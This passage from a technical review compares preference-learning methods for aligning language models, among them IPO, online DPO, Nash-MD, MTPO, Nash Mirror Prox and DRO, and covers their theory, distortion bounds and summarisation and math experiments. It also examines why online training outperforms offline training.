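Expanding the IPO loss gives h² − h/τ plus a constant, where h is again the log-ratio gap between winner and loser. When both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of −h/τ raises each response's probability according to its win rate against that policy. The gradient of h² pulls that probability back toward the reference policy according to log(π(y)/πref(y)), and on average this is the gradient of the KL penalty. Self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself, has the same two terms in the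 same proportion, so the two expected updates differ only by a positive constant factor. Sampling from the current policy also removes the mismatch between h² and the KL penalty that Tang and colleagues had identified in offline IPO.

Online DPO's solution generally differs from the equilibrium because its logistic loss matches log-odds. With two responses and an 80% majority, its log-ratio gap differs from the equilibrium's by as much as DPO's differs from IPO's on a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the solutions agree only when people are evenly split. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

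IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to pairs of responses drawn from Nash-MD's geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, which keeps the comparisons closer to the reference policy's text. With α = 0 it is online IPO, and with α = 1 it trains against the reference policy alone. Like every IPO variant, it updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas Nash-MD updates only one. Updating both can make the gradient less noisy.

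For a given α, IPO-MD and the practical version of Nash-MD have the same fixed point, although their updates differ. There, the trained policy is the best response to the mixture, and the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with penalty τ/(1 − α). With α = 0.25, for example, that penalty is a third stronger than τ. Developers who deploy the trained policy are therefore not deploying an exact equilibrium of the original game.

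### Whole conversations and faster convergence

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which Calandriello co-authored, extends the game to conversations. The rater compares two complete conversations, so the feedback can reward a question that becomes useful only several turns later. The paper's algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), raises the policy's win rate against its current self and limits each step with the same pull towards the reference policy as Nash-MD. Its latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium. Unlike Nash-MD's bound, however, the speed of convergence depends, according to Munos and colleagues, on the smallest non-zero probability under the reference policy, which is tiny for long texts.

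In the Education Dialogue task, a model acts as a teacher and guides a student through a topic. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and also judged the results. Every method trained on whole conversations clearly beat the single-turn baselines, and both variants of MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF. Because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, this comparison measures how well each method learned Gemini Ultra's preferences, and human raters might judge differently. In the Car Dealer task, the aim was the highest sale price, and MTPO earned slightly more than RLHF. That advantage cannot come from representing cyclic preferences, because the preferences in this task followed the Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't allow cycles.

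Progress on convergence came from Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, the original version of their Proximal Point paper. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, takes two steps per iteration. It first computes an improved opponent from the current policy, then goes back and updates the current policy against that opponent. For τ up to 1/2 and a step size of 2τ, they prove

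KL(π* ‖ πK) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−K) / (2τ)

after K iterations. At τ = 0.1, a divergence of 0.01 needs 35 iterations, or 70 calls to the preference model, compared with about 80,000 steps in the Nash-MD bound. These are guarantees rather than measured speeds, and like the Nash-MD theorem this one assumes exact updates. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another mirror-descent method whose latest policy converges, at a rate that adapts to additive structure in the preferences.

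The practical version of Nash Mirror Prox replaces the two exact steps with ordinary gradient steps and a slowly moving copy of the policy. In tests on Gemma-2B, a small open model, the judge preferred Nash Mirror Prox's responses to those of online IPO 53% of the time, online DPO 56% and Nash-MD 64%. Online DPO also beat Nash-MD 58% of the time, even though online DPO does not solve the game in general. Evidently, the method with the better guarantee of reaching the equilibrium does not always do best after limited training.

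### How satisfied people are on average

These convergence theorems don't establish whether the equilibrium is a good outcome for people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang address that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment* using social choice theory, the study of voting rules. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where the constant k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At k = 5, someone who assigns two responses utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Under this model, each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, although the population as a whole may not.

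A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy within a given KL distance of the reference can achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. For Nash learning they prove that it is at most

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. The bound holds for every reference policy, KL limit and sampling distribution that covers all the responses. The proof needs little beyond the definition of equilibrium. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, and in this model a policy with far lower average utility could not do so.

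No method can guarantee less distortion when each person makes one comparison and there are many responses. Suppose a small minority assigns a utility of 1 to response *a* and 0 to every other response, while the majority assigns 0 to *a* and a tiny positive utility to the others. For suitable group sizes, the comparisons between any two responses split evenly, so they do not identify *a*, although it has the highest average utility. If each person makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to any method that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response.

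RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this model, and it is higher than that of Nash learning. Without a KL limit, it is at least about k for large k, twice the Nash figure, and at most the square of the Nash bound. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k. In the example behind this result, a response c appears in almost all comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The fitted scores of two other responses, a and b, reflect how they do against c, and can rank a and b in the wrong order. The KL limit then leaves the policy to choose between a and b. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound.

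This is the best theoretical support for Nash learning so far, but the exponential gap requires sampling and reference distributions that differ enormously. When the two are the same, as when developers collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, the only proven gap is the smaller one, about twofold for large k. The KL-penalised version of the guarantee also compares the Nash policy only with policies no further from the reference than it is, so a policy that barely differs from the reference can satisfy the guarantee even if it isn't very good.

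Low distortion does not protect minorities either. If one response beats every other by majority, the unpenalised equilibrium gives it all the probability. Suppose k = 10, 60% of people value y1 at 0.5 and y2 at 0, and the other 40% value y1 at 0 and y2 at 1. People then choose y1 in about 60% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always gives y1. Average utility is 0.3, when y2 would give 0.4, and 40% of people get nothing they value. Unpenalised RLHF also always gives y1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers guarantees for groups instead of the population average.

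Nash learning removes IPO's dependence on the sampling distribution. In the earlier Condorcet example, narrow majorities preferred y1 to each alternative, but IPO with uniform sampling ranked y2 first because y2 had a higher average win rate. Without a penalty, the Nash equilibrium under any sampling distribution is y1, the only response that no other response beats by majority.

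## Experiments on language models and use by others

The proofs about IPO and Nash learning assume exact optimisation, which nobody can do on a language model. Calandriello and co-authors published two practical tests in 2023 and 2024, both on summarisation. The policies had 770 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries instead of people. The results are dated, and the ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

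### Two summarisation studies

For the Nash paper, Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons where the raters were confident, the preference model matched their choice about 78% of the time, and the reward model, which gives each summary a single score, did so about 76% of the time. The difference is small, and it need not come from cyclic preferences, because the preference model also has the advantage of reading both summaries together.

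They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy. PaLM 2 preferred Nash-MD's summaries to the RLHF policy's 59.8% of the time when the reference policy had a weight of 0.125 in the mixture. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat that model 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 14.8%. Munos and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to its one opponent. This policy's objective was the same as IPO's with the reference policy as the sampling distribution, so the result is evidence for letting the opponent change during training.

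The evidence that Nash-MD beats RLHF is weaker. At mixture weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, its win rates against the RLHF policy were 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1%, and pure self-play scored 48.9%. The margin of error, at most 2.3 points, covers the choice of summaries but not the variation between training runs, so the peak at 0.125 may be partly due to luck. Munos and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that one method is better, and they did little tuning. RLHF also used a reward model while the Nash methods used a preference model, so differences between those two models affect the comparison.

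Calandriello and colleagues tuned the methods more thoroughly in their 2024 paper on online training. They used a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, with news articles as prompts, and trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2 preferred online IPO, with the standard deviation across the nine pairings of seeds. The best τ for online IPO was 1.

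| Opponent | Online IPO preferred | Standard deviation | Opponent's best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 | 1 |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 | 5 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 2.5 | 10 |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 3.0 | 0.008 |
| RL with a reward model | 79.1% | 1.2 | 0.05 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed equally well, and both beat the other methods. Their margin over RL is probably inflated, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the RL baseline first, by comparing six values of τ after 10,000 steps. For the other methods, they searched over checkpoints up to 30,000 steps and kept whichever did best against that fixed baseline. Nash-MD's τ of 0.008 is also odd. It matches the value in the Nash paper but is far outside the range of 0.1 to 10 that Calandriello and colleagues give for their search.

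The comparison with DPO is fairer, because both methods had the same search. The best values of τ, 5 for DPO and 1.25 for IPO, roughly agree with theory, under which these settings should regularise about equally strongly near the reference policy. But DPO's lower score does not confirm the proof about unanimous labels, because the labels in this experiment recorded disagreement. The preference model supplied a probability for each pair, and the loss weighted the two possible outcomes accordingly.

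The size of online IPO's win also conflicts with its own formula. At τ = 1, the exact equilibrium can make no response more than e, or about 2.7, times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so its win rate against any opponent can be at most 2.7 times the reference policy's. In the Nash paper, the starting model beat the RLHF policy 1% of the time. If the starting model did about as badly against the RL baseline here, the equilibrium would win less than 3% of comparisons, but online IPO won 79.1%. The trained policy was evidently not close to the equilibrium. A difference in how the code measures log-probabilities could account for this, as a later correction to another IPO implementation suggests.

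### Why fresh responses help

In the same experiments, the online versions of IPO and DPO clearly beat the offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues warned that the task favoured online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which Calandriello co-authored, investigated the cause. An online method's preference model learns from the same human comparisons that an offline method uses directly, so the online method's advantage is not simply that it has more information.

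They took four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. For each, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, then relabelled every pair with its judgments, which they treated as the truth. Offline IPO trained a policy on the relabelled pairs. Online IPO used those pairs to train a smaller "proxy" preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the policy. Both policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the same loss.

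Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate, as judged by the golden model, against its KL divergence from the starting model. In both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in what it had learned. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. They varied the learning rate, regularisation and length of training only for the offline method, so tuning cannot explain the gap. The comparison doesn't account for compute, and online training uses more of it.

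Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations, one of which was that online training sees a wider range of responses. They saved everything that an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the policy came close to the online result. With the data in their original order, offline training repeats the online run step for step, so the order matters as well as the content. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses need only come from a policy close to the current one.

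Tang and colleagues also tested whether the low quality of the offline responses was another possible explanation. They generated pairs from the final online policies, which wrote much better responses, and had the golden model label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. They interpret this as a failure of the theory, which in their reading predicts that IPO will improve on whatever policy produced the data. They attribute the failure to the assumption that the data cover all possible responses.

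Coverage is a real problem, but even exact IPO need not match good responses that lie far from the reference policy. After the KL penalty, IPO's optimum is only guaranteed to score as well as a copy of the sampling distribution, which has a win rate of one half and a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from the reference. At τ = 0.1, the default in this study, a divergence of 5 makes the penalty equal to the whole win rate.

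The next explanation was that offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. Any policy can act as a classifier by picking whichever of two responses has gained more probability relative to the reference policy. Offline policies were indeed less accurate, peaking at about 70%, while the proxy preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training data. But greater accuracy was not associated with better responses. Online policies classified the fixed pairs at about chance level or slightly below, and still wrote better responses than offline policies. The probability of the winning responses in the dataset fell in every experiment, most sharply offline, which is the likelihood displacement that the IPO loss permits.

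Perhaps the gap between online and offline training came from losses that contrast the better of two responses with the worse. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response. The gap remained except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training did about as well as online. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so the range of responses explains much more of the gap for imitation than for IPO.

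They also enlarged the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters while keeping the same proxy model. Performance improved, but the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed only slowly. The gap between training on shuffled online data and true online training narrowed faster on two of the three tasks. Even 11 billion parameters is small, and the trend does not show whether the gap would disappear at greater scale.

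Offline training did benefit from data close to the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from that model gave better results than pairs drawn entirely from later policies, even when the responses in the later pairs differed more in quality. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline methods need not always do worse than online ones, because a developer who regularly refreshes the dataset with new responses is in effect training online.

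The authors note that they used open datasets and did not test state-of-the-art models. The golden model also gives a definite winner for each pair, so the study cannot show how either form of training handles disagreement between people, whether an 80% majority or a divided population. Every main experiment used IPO or simple imitation, so the extension to DPO depends on the authors' expectation that similar losses behave alike.

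### Single ratings, mathematics and distillation

Comparisons are expensive to collect, whereas users of a chatbot often rate single responses with a thumbs up or down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, a paper that Calandriello co-authored, introduced direct reward optimisation (DRO) for such data. Each record contains a prompt, one response and a numerical rating r(y). The loss is

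½ (r(y) − V − τ log(π(y)/πref(y)))²

where V is a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. At the optimum it equals τ log Z, which cancels in DPO but not here, with only one response. DRO therefore trains a second network to estimate V.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses, against Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked as good or bad. PaLM 2, used as the judge, judged DRO's responses better than KTO's 63.4% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 57.5% with 3-billion-parameter models. The researchers tried three values of τ for KTO and kept the best, while DRO used a default of 1. But KTO was at a disadvantage because they converted each rating into good or bad, depending on whether it was above the average for its training batch, whereas DRO used the rating itself. DRO did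 much better with a second network. In a shorter run, it beat the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate networks and 55.5% when one network did both jobs. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

Unlike Nash learning, DRO assumes that each response has one reward, so it cannot represent the cyclic preferences that motivated the Nash paper. It avoids the Bradley–Terry model because it never has to convert scores into the probability of winning a comparison.

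A single score is easier to defend in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xiong, Shi and colleagues, again including Calandriello, trained models that solve problems in up to six rounds, writing Python code and reading its output. They adapted DPO and KTO to compare whole solutions and excluded the interpreter's output from the loss, since the model did not write it. They trained for three iterations on 60,000 prompts in total. In each iteration, they sampled 30 solutions per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one to add variety.

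The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1's score rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained less, rising 2.2 points on GSM8K to reach 86.3% and 3.5 points on MATH to reach 54.5%. Current models score far higher, but the gains show that preference training could improve on supervised fine-tuning even when the only feedback was whether the answer was right. Xiong and colleagues also found that updating the reference policy after each round, which lets the model drift further from its start, gave better scores than keeping it fixed. They suggest that a fixed reference protects performance on other tasks, so the better choice depends on what the developer wants to preserve.

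This paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model and uses neither IPO nor a Nash method. That is reasonable for the task, since ranking right answers above wrong ones cannot create a cycle. But if a right answer is always preferred to a wrong one, the labels are unanimous, and the models improved even though DPO is weak on such labels.

Fixed data also caused problems in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher is an imperfect model of good text, so a student may copy its errors and move further from good text. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. To detect it, they treated one model, the oracle, as the ground truth, trained a teacher to imitate the oracle, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. They then measured the student's distance from both. Teacher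 hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed dataset, and generating new data during training reduced it. They identify data diversity as the key factor. For IPO, by contrast, diverse data without the online order had closed little of the gap on most datasets.

### Comparisons and adoption by others

Hugging Face, the company that maintains the open training library TRL, compared IPO, DPO and KTO in early 2024 on two models with 7 billion parameters. IPO did badly at first because of an error in TRL, which summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response instead of averaging them. After consulting the IPO team, Hugging Face corrected the code and repeated the tests. IPO then performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data.

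The correction changes more than a detail. The IPO loss in the original derivation uses the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to the sum. For two responses of n tokens each, averaging gives

(h/n − 1/(2τ))² = (1/n²) (h − n/(2τ))²

which has the same minimum as the original loss with τ divided by n. For responses of 100 tokens, a nominal τ of 1 acts like 0.01. When responses differ in length, the two losses no longer match at any τ, and the proof that IPO maximises the average win rate does not cover the averaged version. If Calandriello and colleagues also averaged over tokens in their summarisation study, that would explain how online IPO could move so far from the reference policy at τ = 1. It would also bring IPO's setting much closer to Nash-MD's 0.008.

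TRL offers IPO as an option for both offline and online training, and it has also included a trainer for Nash-MD. Developers can therefore try the methods without writing them from scratch, but this isn't evidence that anyone used them to train a released model. Citations aren't evidence of use either. Xiong and colleagues, for example, cite both IPO and Nash learning as related work but build their own method on DPO and KTO.

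Their survey of the field in 2024 credits repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, and variants of that procedure, with some of the best open models of the time, and cites Qwen and Meta for their use in industry. These developers had adopted the practice the online–offline study supports, training on fresh responses, but kept the DPO loss that the IPO paper criticises.
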